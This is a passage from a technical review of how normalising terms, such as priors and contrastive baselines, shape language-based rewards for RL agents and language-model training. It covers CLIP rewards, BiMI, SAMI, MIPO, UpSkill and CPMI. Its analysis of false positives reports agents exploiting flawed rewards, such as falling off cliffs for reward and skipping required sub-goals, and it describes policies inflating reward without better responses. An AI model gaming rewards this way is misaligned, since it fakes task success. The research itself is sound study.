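They also compared their skills with those of Eysenbach and colleagues on Ant. Their own skills varied much less from one run to the next, and a second controller could combine them to reach a goal, which it couldn't do with Eysenbach and colleagues' skills. But the two methods use different mutual informations, so this comparison doesn't test the two normalising terms either. Eysenbach and colleagues' method rewards skills for being recognisable from a state, while theirs rewards skills for making the next state predictable given the current one.

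### Language goals on a fixed list

When goals are given in language, a trained vision-language model usually replaces the skill classifier. *MineDojo* (2022) introduced MineCLIP, a reward model trained on YouTube videos of the game Minecraft, and reports that its scores agree well with human judgements. MineCLIP is a variant of CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into vectors and learn to place each image near its own caption. On tasks whose success the game could check, the agent received both MineCLIP's reward and the true one, so success on those tasks doesn't by itself show how good MineCLIP's reward was.

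Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, used ordinary CLIP and gave the agent no true reward at all. They score the current image o against the goal l and a list of alternative goals:

p = exp(f(o)·g(l)/T) / Σ exp(f(o)·g(l′)/T), summed over the goals l′ on the list

Here f and g are the image and text vectors, and T is a temperature that sets how sharply p concentrates on the best match. If p exceeds a threshold β, the reward is 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise the reward is 0.

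This is in effect an instruction-side reward. With an ideally trained CLIP and the matching temperature, exp(f(o)·g(l)/T) is proportional to p(o|l)/p(o). Dividing by the sum cancels p(o) and leaves the posterior over the goals under a uniform prior, regardless of how often each goal appears in web captions. With K goals on the list, the PMI is log(Kp), so the threshold β is equivalent to a PMI threshold of log(Kβ) nats. For instance, a β of 0.5 would correspond to 1.6 nats with ten goals and 3.4 with sixty.

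Adding a goal to the list can only lower p. A longer list can therefore remove false positives (rewards for trajectories that don't fulfil the instruction) but can't create them. However, if the new goal is a paraphrase of the old one, the longer list will also reject correct trajectories.

Baumli and colleagues draw the alternatives once and use them throughout training, which keeps the reward from varying at random but could leave gaps for the agent to exploit. They trained agents to find, lift and place objects in a simulated house and to open apps on an Android device, first ten common apps and then fifty more. The true reward rose along with CLIP's, though a gap between them persisted, and it never fell while CLIP's kept rising during the training they ran. The fixed list caused no visible trouble, possibly because the agent could reach all the alternative goals and could receive a mistaken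 reward only once per episode.

Larger CLIP models, from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, separated successes from failures better on recorded trajectories and also produced better agents. The prompt "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]". These experiments vary the scorer and the prompt but don't measure the effect of the alternatives.

### A neutral description as the baseline

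A single neutral text can stand in for the list. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, pair a goal such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" with the baseline "a humanoid robot". Let s, g and b be CLIP's vectors for the image, the goal and the baseline, each scaled to length 1. The reward is

R = 1 − ½ ‖α proj(s) + (1 − α) s − g‖²

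where proj(s) is the point nearest to s on the line through b and g, and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0 this is just the similarity between image and goal, s·g. At α = 1, a little algebra shows that R depends on the image only through s·g − s·b, which measures how much better the image fits the goal than the baseline. If similarities behave like log-probabilities up to a scale, this difference corresponds to log p(image|goal) − log p(image|baseline). The baseline is then a content-free context on the trajectory side.

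Unlike PMI, this reward rises only until the projection reaches g and then falls, so an image can't keep increasing its reward by fitting the baseline ever worse. For α between 0 and 1, image content unrelated to the difference between the two texts still affects the reward, with a weight of (1 − α)², or a quarter of its original weight at α = 0.5.

Rocamonde and colleagues varied α on two standard control problems. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the reward was highest for an upright pole at every value of α, and α had little effect. In MountainCar, where a car has to climb out of a valley, a larger α made the reward follow the slope of the hill more closely, but only after they added realistic textures to the scene. Agents solved CartPole and the textured MountainCar every time for most values of α. They couldn't train an agent to solve MountainCar without the textures.

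The baseline clearly changed the shape of the reward in one environment, but whether training worked depended on the textures. Rocamonde and colleagues report that most intermediate values of α did better than 0 or 1. King and Flanigan found something similar in dialogue tracking when they subtracted only part of the prior.

They also trained a simulated humanoid on eight poses. It succeeded every time on five of them, including kneeling and the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. One author judged success from videos. These success rates don't separate the effect of the baseline text from that of the CLIP model. Only the largest public version of CLIP was good enough for the poses that worked.

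### Measuring the prior while the agent learns

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* contains the most direct test of a normalising term in training. Its reward, BiMI (short for binary mutual information), is the one described earlier, which subtracts an instruction's recent frequency from a binary payment for passing a similarity threshold. The threshold should let about 90% of correct examples through. The frequency serves as an estimate of the prior, and the paper computes it from the previous round of play in two steps:

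1. For each instruction, count the share of time steps at which its score passes the threshold.
2. Divide that share by the sum of the shares of all instructions, so that the results add up to 1.

This is the average posterior over recent trajectories, with each one rounded to 0 or 1. The earlier example gave a reward of 0.4 for climbing the ladder, which passes on 60% of steps. Because of the division in the second step, that reward is correct only if the shares of all instructions already add up to 1. If the other shares add up to another 60%, the reward is 0.5.

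The division also hides a scorer's tendency to approve of everything. The paper uses 97 instructions for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game. If all 97 pass equally often, each has an estimated prior of about 1% and a reward of 0.99, whether the scorer approves on 1% of steps or on 90%. The term can only correct for instructions that pass more often than the others.

The experiments cover three environments: Montezuma's Revenge, a maze called Minigrid in which the agent must touch objects in a given order, and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. One scorer uses the latest frame and the other uses a stretch of recent play. In their original form, both give the similarity as the reward at every step, up to a cap of 2 per instruction. The table gives a score that combines success rates on all the instructions.

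| Reward in addition to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Latest frame, original | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 |
| Latest frame, binary | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Latest frame, binary minus frequency | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| Recent play, original | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Recent play, binary | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
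| Recent play, binary minus frequency | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.42 |
| Latest frame, binary minus frequency, with novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| Recent play, binary minus frequency, with novelty bonus | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Comparing "binary" with "binary minus frequency" isolates the effect of the normalising term. The term raised the score in all four comparisons outside Crafter, by 3 to 20% and about 14% on average. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* gives 23%, apparently counting percentage points relative to the original scorers. Three of the four gains are smaller than the variation the paper reports for the runs with the term, and the fourth is barely larger.

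In Crafter, the normalising term lowered the score by 26% for one scorer and 15% for the other, roughly three times the reported variation. This is the term's clearest measured effect, and it is harmful. According to the paper, this happens because Crafter requires the agent to repeat some tasks, such as drinking water, and the term penalises the repetition. A high frequency can mean that the scorer approves too easily or that the agent does the task often, and the estimate doesn't distinguish between the two. A better estimate wouldn't fix this, because even an exact PMI would give little reward for a common task.

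In Montezuma's Revenge, BiMI with the novelty bonus did much better than the bonus alone. The table doesn't show how much the frequency term contributed, because it has no run that combines the bonus with only the binary reward. In Minigrid, the combination did only slightly better than the bonus alone, and in Crafter it did much worse.

### False positives and missed successes

With either scorer in its original form, agents did worse than with no language reward, by a wide margin in Minigrid and Crafter. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs. Tests on recorded play did not reveal this problem. On test recordings of Crafter, 98% of the pairs the latest-frame scorer accepted were correct, and it accepted 98% of the correct pairs, but the agent trained with it scored 9.40, compared with 16.8 without it. Some of that loss may come from the instructions, which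 prescribe a fixed sequence and do not account for events such as a zombie attack.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* separates the kinds of error by replacing the scorer with rewards computed from the game's internal data. The agents had to leave three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge through a particular door. All agents in the table also received a novelty bonus. Learning speed is measured as the area under the learning curve, averaged over five runs.

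| Instruction reward | Learning speed | Reached the door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Correct | 0.608 | 100% |
| Small rewards for coming near a target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Rewards for targets in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

The first row is equivalent to missing every success, and it lowers performance only slightly compared with correct rewards. False positives lower it far more. When order didn't matter, agents went straight for the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without first getting the key. The comparison depends on the novelty bonus, though, because the bonus gives the agent something to learn from when it receives no instruction reward. Without either reward, the agent never reached the door.

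In another test, the paper either removed a percentage of the correct rewards or added a reward of 0.1 in the same percentage of irrelevant states. The additions did more damage, even though each was a tenth the size of a correct reward. But a game has far more irrelevant states than sub-goals, so equal percentages may not mean equal numbers of errors.

Missed successes shrink the reward gap between correct and wrong behaviour, but false positives can reverse it. If the scorer recognises a correct behaviour only half the time, that behaviour still earns 0.5 on average, more than a wrong one that earns nothing. But a wrong behaviour that always earns 0.6 would earn more than the correct one.

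The paper also states a theorem that false positives slow learning without limit, but the proof establishes less. It gives an upper bound on one source of error when the reward never overestimates a state's value, and the paper then argues that no comparable formula is available when the reward does. The paper suggests this is because overvalued states draw the agent towards more overvalued states. This is plausible, and the simulated rewards support it, but the lack of an upper bound does not prove that learning is slow.

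### Choosing which way to err

If the normalising term is too low for one trajectory, that trajectory's reward will be too high. Unless the whole group shares the error, the inflated reward affects training like any other false positive.

Leaving the given instruction out of a sampled sum can produce a mistaken reward of 30 nats, which adds as much to the total reward as 13 correct trajectories at 2.3 nats each. This is a reason to include the instruction, even though doing so caps the reward at log K. Good trajectories still score higher than those that ignore the instruction under this cap.

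Setting a high threshold as a precaution also makes rewards rarer. BiMI on its own brought only a small gain in Montezuma's Revenge, which the paper attributes to how rarely it gives a reward. An agent that never passes the threshold learns nothing from the reward, so a high threshold needs to be combined with a separate source of exploration.

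## Training language models

When a language model answers a prompt, the response is the trajectory, and the prompt, or one part of it, is the instruction. There is no environment to cancel out, and the model that generated the response can also score it, so p(τ|g) is exact for that model. The normalising term must still be estimated, and trainers have done this using other instructions, prompts with the instruction deleted, and responses to unrelated prompts.

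### Scoring every response under every set of principles

*Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAMI, a method for training a model to follow written principles without human ratings. As described earlier, SAMI normalises a table of scores over both constitutions and responses. A language model writes each principle and its opposite, such as giving clear answers and giving vague ones. For dialogue, the four constitutions combine helpful or unhelpful with harmless or harmful. For each query, SAMI draws two constitutions, with one response for each, and updates the model so that each response matches its own constitution.

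Normalising over constitutions estimates the marginal likelihood with a sum over sampled constitutions, including the given instruction. This assumes only that the sampled constitutions represent the prior. The estimated pointwise mutual information cannot exceed log K, where K is the number of constitutions in the sum, so with two constitutions the ceiling is 0.69 nats.

Normalising over responses requires a stronger assumption. If all constitutions are equally likely whatever the query, the probability of a constitution given a response is proportional to p(τ|g)/p(τ). Fränken and colleagues then drop p(τ) by assuming it is the same for every sampled response. This can fail badly when responses differ in length. Suppose a short response has a log-probability of −50 under its own constitution and −55 under the other, and a long one has −100 and −105. Each response's log-probability is 5 nats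 higher under its own constitution, and normalising over constitutions gives both a score of 0.69. Normalising over responses gives the short one 0.69 and the long one −44.3, because the short one is far more probable under either constitution. Dividing log-probabilities by length would reduce the gap but can introduce its own length bias. In the dialogue experiment, responses grew longer during training, which Fränken and colleagues attribute to how their normalisation over responses handles length.

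Mistral-7B, a base model, was trained for three rounds, and GPT-4 judged which of two responses better followed a constitution that called for both helpfulness and harmlessness. After a correction for length, the trained model beat the base model on 66% of queries from a helpfulness data set and 77% from a harmlessness data set. Against the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, it won 54% and 57%. With 250 queries in each set, the standard error is about 3 points, so 54% is barely distinguishable from chance.

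Because these win rates use a single constitution, they don't show whether the responses depend on it. A model that became helpful and harmless even when told to be neither would win just as often. A later experiment is more informative because it trained Llama 3 70B on varied principles for summaries, such as writing like a pirate or using emojis. The trained model beat the base model 60% of the time on principles from training and 63% on five new ones.

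The reported mutual information is harder to interpret. Before training, the lower bound was 1.27 for helpful queries and 1.91 for harmless ones, with no unit given. Under either normalisation, the bound can't exceed log K, which is 0.69 nats or 1 bit for two constitutions and 1.39 nats or 2 bits for four. A value of 1.91 is therefore possible only with four constitutions and base-2 logarithms, in which case the bound for harmless queries started within 0.09 bits of its maximum. The win rate improved more on those queries than on the helpful ones, so an increase in this estimate can't explain most of that improvement. The bound for summaries started at only 0.10 to 0.19 when a weaker model wrote the principles, which left far more room to rise.

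Training for too long with SAMI made the model forget what it knew and write "gibberish". SAMI's loss falls when a response becomes more probable under its own constitution, and also when it becomes less probable under the other one. The second change lowers the normalising term without making the response better. Fränken and colleagues protect the model mainly by stopping training early. They restart each round from the original model, and the last round of the dialogue experiment makes only six updates of 128 examples each. They report that a KL penalty for moving away from the original model didn't help in initial tests.

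### Rejected responses as the normalising term

Nam and colleagues avoid calculating the normalising term. Their method, MIPO, uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference model. People normally decide which response is better, but in MIPO the reference model writes the preferred response from the correct prompt and the rejected one from an incomplete or wrong prompt.

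As a classifier learns to distinguish two kinds of text, its score approaches the log-ratio of their probabilities. The source of the rejected responses therefore determines the denominator, so a trainer can change this normalising term by drawing those responses from a different source.

In the main experiments, a prompt consists of a query x and a description c of the user's preferences. Nam and colleagues tried three sources of rejected responses:

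- **Missing context:** the model sees the query without a description, so the denominator is p(τ|x). This is the counterpart of an unconditional score, with the query kept in place.
- **Random context:** the model sees the query with another user's description, so the denominator is the average of p(τ|x, c′) over users.
- **Reshuffled pairs:** the rejected response is the preferred response from another example, so the denominator is an average over queries as well as users.

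A larger language model scored the responses for how well they suited the user. The table shows the resulting win rates, averaged over four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. For the first two data sets, the models' responses were compared with ones that real users had preferred, and for the third, with GPT-4o's personalised responses.

| Source of rejected responses | Community Alignment | PRISM | Multifaceted Bench |
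|---|---|---|---|
| No training, description in the prompt | 73.9% | 59.4% | 66.4% |
| Reshuffled pairs | 80.7% | 66.4% | 70.6% |
| Random context | 80.8% | 70.3% | 77.8% |
| Missing context | 85.7% | 70.5% | 84.2% |

Reshuffling does worst on average because it rewards the model for the wrong thing. The log-ratio splits into two parts:

log [p(τ|x, c) / p(τ)] = log [p(τ|x) / p(τ)] + log [p(τ|x, c) / p(τ|x)]

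The first part measures how well the response fits the query, and the second how well it fits the user. If the preferred response explains random variables and the rejected one is a recipe, the model can distinguish them by topic alone and learns little about the user. Nam and colleagues likewise argue that the two responses should differ only in the user's description. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, which have no separate description, they found reshuffled pairs about as good as responses to random prompts.

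They also ran SAMI on the personalisation data, along with a version of InfoNCE that normalises only over contexts. Comparing the two shows what normalising over responses adds. SAMI did better in 11 of 15 combinations of model and data set and tied in one, with an average win rate of 77.3% against 73.2% for the InfoNCE version. So normalising over responses seems to help training, even though it rests on the less plausible assumption. One possible reason is that it compares different responses to the same prompt, and generating an answer also involves selecting among possible responses to a prompt.

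MIPO averaged 78.6%, 1.3 points above SAMI. Selection could account for this lead, because Nam and colleagues report MIPO's result with the best source of rejected responses for each combination.

### A missing context is not an average context

Nam and colleagues justify using either missing or random contexts on the grounds that p(τ|x) equals the average of p(τ|x, c′) over users, an equality questioned earlier. If it held, rejected responses from the two sources would have the same distribution, and any difference between the trained models would be due to chance. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on Multifaceted Bench, the win rate was 74.6% with missing contexts and 56.0% with random ones, with standard deviations of 3.0 and 3.6 points over three runs. The gap of almost 19 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. Differences in training could explain part of it, since Nam and colleagues tuned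 the learning rate and trained some models for longer on this data set. Missing contexts were better in only 7 of the 12 comparisons, so they aren't reliably better.

The equality probably fails because a model given no description of the user writes a generic answer, rather than picking a user at random and writing for that person. Nam and colleagues give the example of explaining random variables to someone with a PhD in mathematics or to a seventh-grader. The table shows made-up probabilities for three possible explanations, assuming the two users are equally common.

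| Explanation | PhD | Seventh-grader | Average | No description | PhD's reward, average as denominator | PhD's reward, no description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure theory | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 2.77 |
| Textbook definition | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0 | −1.49 |
| Dice and coins | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.15 | −3.02 | −2.01 |

The reward equals the PMI only when its denominator is the average. The textbook definition is equally likely for both users, so its PMI is zero, but the missing-context reward penalises it by 1.49 nats. That reward also gives the measure-theory answer 2.77 nats, four times the maximum PMI of log 2 = 0.69 nats. If training maximises the reward minus a KL penalty of equal weight, the PhD user gets the measure-theory answer 90% of the time with the average as the denominator and 99.7% of the time with the missing context.

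For personalisation, this error is useful. The judge's instructions assign a score of 1 to a general response and 5 to one that sufficiently addresses the user's preference, so the missing-context reward and the judge both penalise generic answers. The win rates don't show which denominator estimates PMI better, because a wrong normalising term can produce a better reward if its error favours what the trainer wants. The same error could hurt an agent. If a robot usually stands still without an instruction, a missing-context reward would penalise it for standing still when told to wait.

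RMiPO, another preference-training method, uses an unconditional score of the full response. This score leaves out the query as well as the description, so stock phrases such as "Sure, I'll do that now" can again get too much reward.

### More rejected responses, and implausible ones

Nam and colleagues also varied the number of random-context responses per preferred response on Multifaceted Bench. As a control, they replaced the rejected responses with random letters and digits. For comparison, the table also includes their results for prompting without training and for supervised training on the preferred responses alone.

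| Model | Prompting only | Supervised training | Random characters | 1 rejected | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.8% | 79.0% | 79.8% | 89.7% | 89.3% | 91.7% | 94.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.3% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 94.8% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 39.7% | 34.5% | 56.0% | 54.8% | 57.1% | 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 70.6% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 78.6% |

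Increasing the number of rejected responses from one to ten raised the win rate by 3 points on average, but lowered it for one model. The test set has only 84 prompts, so each prompt changes the win rate by 1.2 points. Nam and colleagues attribute the gains to a tighter InfoNCE bound from using more rejected responses. That explanation holds only if the loss compares all the responses at once, but the DPO loss they use compares two at a time. If each rejected response forms its own pair, using ten gives the model ten times as many updates, which could produce the same gains.

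Each preferred response probably needs only one rejected response to define the right target. A single pair is a very poor estimate of the average over users, but the model learns from thousands of pairs with different random users. This is an advantage over a computed reward, whose logarithm is biased for every response when there are too few samples.

The results with random characters as the rejected responses show that the denominator has to consist of plausible responses, because any fluent text is easy to tell from random characters, whatever the user wants. For three of the four models, these results were within a point of those from supervised training, as one would expect if the rejected responses taught the model nothing about the context.

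### A frozen reference model or the changing policy

MIPO's implied reward comes entirely from the reference model. To test the alternative, Nam and colleagues trained models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the reward

log π(τ|x, c) − log π(τ|x)

where π is the model being trained. Across five models and three data sets, this gave an average win rate of 65.1%, compared with 67.0% for prompting alone and 78.6% for MIPO. Nam and colleagues take the result as support for their view that a changing policy can raise the reward without improving its responses.

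This can happen even though PPO treats the reward as a fixed number and doesn't directly push π(τ|x) down. Training only samples responses to prompts with a description, but the model uses the same weights to answer prompts without one. If an update happens to make those answers stranger, π(τ|x) may fall by 10 nats for an ordinary response, which raises the reward for the same text by 10 nats.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the marginal's source, because MIPO and the PPO runs also differ in their training algorithm, and MIPO learns from pairs while PPO uses a computed reward for each response. The results table lists the same PPO result on Community Alignment for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, 72.67% with a standard deviation of 6.05, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error.

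One result suggests, however, that a changing marginal does less harm when another reward also scores the response. Nam and colleagues combined the changing-policy reward with a score from a frozen copy of the model acting as judge. For Qwen2.5-7B, the largest of the five models, this combination beat every other method on all three data sets, with 86.0%, 64.4% and 78.6%, against 81.5%, 58.8% and 73.8% for MIPO. These figures come from single runs. A cleaner test would use PPO throughout and compute the same reward from the current model in one run and from a frozen copy in another.

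### Five strategies, averaged at every token

Shah and colleagues' UpSkill applies skill discovery to language models. Each prompt begins with a strategy number from 1 to N, and the reward encourages responses from which the number can be inferred. The aim is to make repeated attempts at a problem differ. The measure of success is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

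With N = 5, the model can score every response under every strategy, so the normalising term needs no sampling. Shah and colleagues describe the mean of their reward as an estimate of the mutual information, but they average over strategies at every token, so the reward counts the same evidence repeatedly, as in the earlier example of the ten A's.

The mutual information between a response and one of five strategies can't exceed log 5 = 1.61 nats, but the token-level reward can reach 1.61 nats for every token. If the model writes in capital letters only under strategy 3, and each capitalised token has a probability of 0.5 under that strategy, the token's average probability across the five strategies is 0.1, and a response of 100 tokens earns 161 nats. With the correct weights, the response would earn 1.61 nats, nearly all of it for the first token. Shah and colleagues observe that token-level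 differences tend to reflect formatting or paraphrasing rather than different ways of solving a problem. They also tried a reward based on the meaning of whole responses, but it brought no significant improvement.

Their theorem doesn't support the larger reward either. It assumes that the strategies together reproduce the base model's distribution, and that strategies whose responses differ more from the base model's also differ more in accuracy. It then bounds the improvement in pass@k above and below by functions of the true mutual information. Since the true mutual information can't exceed 1.61 nats, the theorem doesn't predict any benefit from raising the token-level sum further.

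Shah and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and tested them on 500 others. They report average gains of about 3% in pass@5 for Qwen and Llama. The table gives changes from the base model in percentage points.

| Training reward | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | +3.8 | +2.8 | +5.2 |
| Correct answers and strategy | +7.0 | +3.6 | −9.8 |
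| Strategy | +5.2 | +0.8 | −8.4 |
| Strategy, with a KL penalty | +4.0 | +2.4 | +0.8 |

As the first two rows show, adding the strategy reward to training for correct answers raised the score by 3.2 points for Qwen and 0.8 points for Llama, but lowered it by 15.0 points for the distilled model. Llama's gain amounts to four of the 500 problems. Shah and colleagues tried several settings and left out runs in which training correctness did not improve or the strategy reward stayed near zero, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. They suggest that the distilled model did worse because it is small and had already been heavily trained.

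UpSkill computes both terms of its reward from the policy being trained. In the runs without correctness labels, a KL penalty kept the policy near the base model. This prevented the distilled model's decline and helped Llama, but slightly reduced Qwen's gain.

A smaller experiment raises the question of whether the strategy reward is needed. A tiny network received three digits and had to combine two of them with an operator to get the third. Training for correctness alone made all five attempts nearly identical, with pass@1 and pass@5 both at 79.3%. The strategy reward raised pass@5 to 89.7% and cut pass@1 to 39.0%. But training from the same starting point with a KL penalty and no strategy reward gave a pass@5 of 92.7 to 94.4% and a pass@1 above 90%. Adding the strategy reward to the penalty lowered pass@5 in every setting.

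Shah and colleagues don't report a run with the average over whole sequences, although they could calculate it from the scores they already compute, so it is unclear whether the gains depend on rewarding the same evidence repeatedly. They might, since only the token-level reward continues to the end of a response.

### Answers in place of instructions

Some rewards for reasoning have the same form as the instruction-side reward, with the correct answer A in place of the instruction and the model's reasoning in place of the trajectory:

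log p(A | question, reasoning) − log p(A | question)

The second term, the answer's likelihood without reasoning, is the same for every attempt at a question, so it cancels in group-based training unless a later step in the calculation prevents this.

*RLPR* (2025) takes the mean probability of the answer's tokens after reasoning, instead of a log-probability, subtracts the same mean without reasoning, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. If the mean is 0.6 without reasoning, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 after three different attempts at reasoning, the rewards are 0, 0 and 0.3. The normalising term, here the mean without reasoning, affects training only through the clipping, which gives the same reward to the two attempts that made the answer less likely.

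*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of reward in pretraining. The model writes reasoning before predicting the next token of an ordinary text, and the reward is how much the reasoning increases that token's log-probability. The baseline is the token's log-probability without reasoning, computed with a slowly moving average of the model's past weights, which is a compromise between a frozen reference and the current policy. If the trainer compares several pieces of reasoning for the same token, this baseline also cancels, so its accuracy matters only when comparing different tokens.

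Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, propose a score called CPMI for labelling the steps of recorded solutions. For each step, CPMI is the change in the log-probability of the correct answer minus the average change for four wrong answers. They use these labels to train a process reward model, a network that judges individual steps of reasoning. The table shows how well this network ranks correct steps above incorrect ones (AUC, where 0.5 is chance) and the accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, when the network picks the best of eight solutions.

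| Terms used for the labels | AUC | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 0.419 | 41.6% |
| Wrong answers only | 0.725 | 40.8% |
| Both | 0.765 | 50.4% |

The correct answer's term already includes a prior, log p(A | question), yet the network trained on it ranks steps worse than chance. Lee and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking. However, a fixed model produced the labels by scoring recorded solutions, and no policy was being trained to increase them.

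A simpler explanation is that some steps make every answer more likely. If a step ends with "so the answer is", the log-probability of any number might rise by 2 nats. The correct answer's term alone would then score the step at 2 nats, while CPMI would score it at zero. Such steps tend to come late in a solution, and late steps are more often labeled incorrect because the test counts every step after the first mistake as incorrect. This could push the AUC below 0.5. Including the wrong answers corrects for this in the same way as dividing an instruction's probability by the total over a list of instructions.

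CPMI averages changes in log-probability, so it doesn't estimate a sum of probabilities from samples. Suppose four wrong answers start out equally likely, and a step raises the log-probability of one by 3 nats, lowers the others by 3 nats each and leaves the correct answer unchanged. The average change for the wrong answers is −1.5 nats, so CPMI gives the step a reward of 1.5 nats even though it makes one wrong answer about twenty times as likely. Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm would instead give a reward of −1.62 nats.

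Lee and colleagues also derive CPMI as an approximation to the Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the answer distributions before and after a step. This divergence is symmetric, so it is equally large whether a step moves the model from a wrong answer to the right one or the reverse. CPMI distinguishes the two cases because it uses the correct answer.

Automatic labels usually come from rollouts, which complete the solution several times from each step and count how often the result is correct. Compared with eight rollouts, CPMI took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens, with a similar AUC (0.765 against 0.759). Part of the reason time fell by less is that the token figure leaves out scoring. Each step requires 20 scores, one for each of five answers under each of four versions of the prompt. Lee and colleagues found CPMI noisy at the start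 of a solution. Using rollouts there and CPMI afterwards raised the average score for finding the first mistake in a solution from 34.6 to 36.8, and still took 70% less time than rollouts alone.
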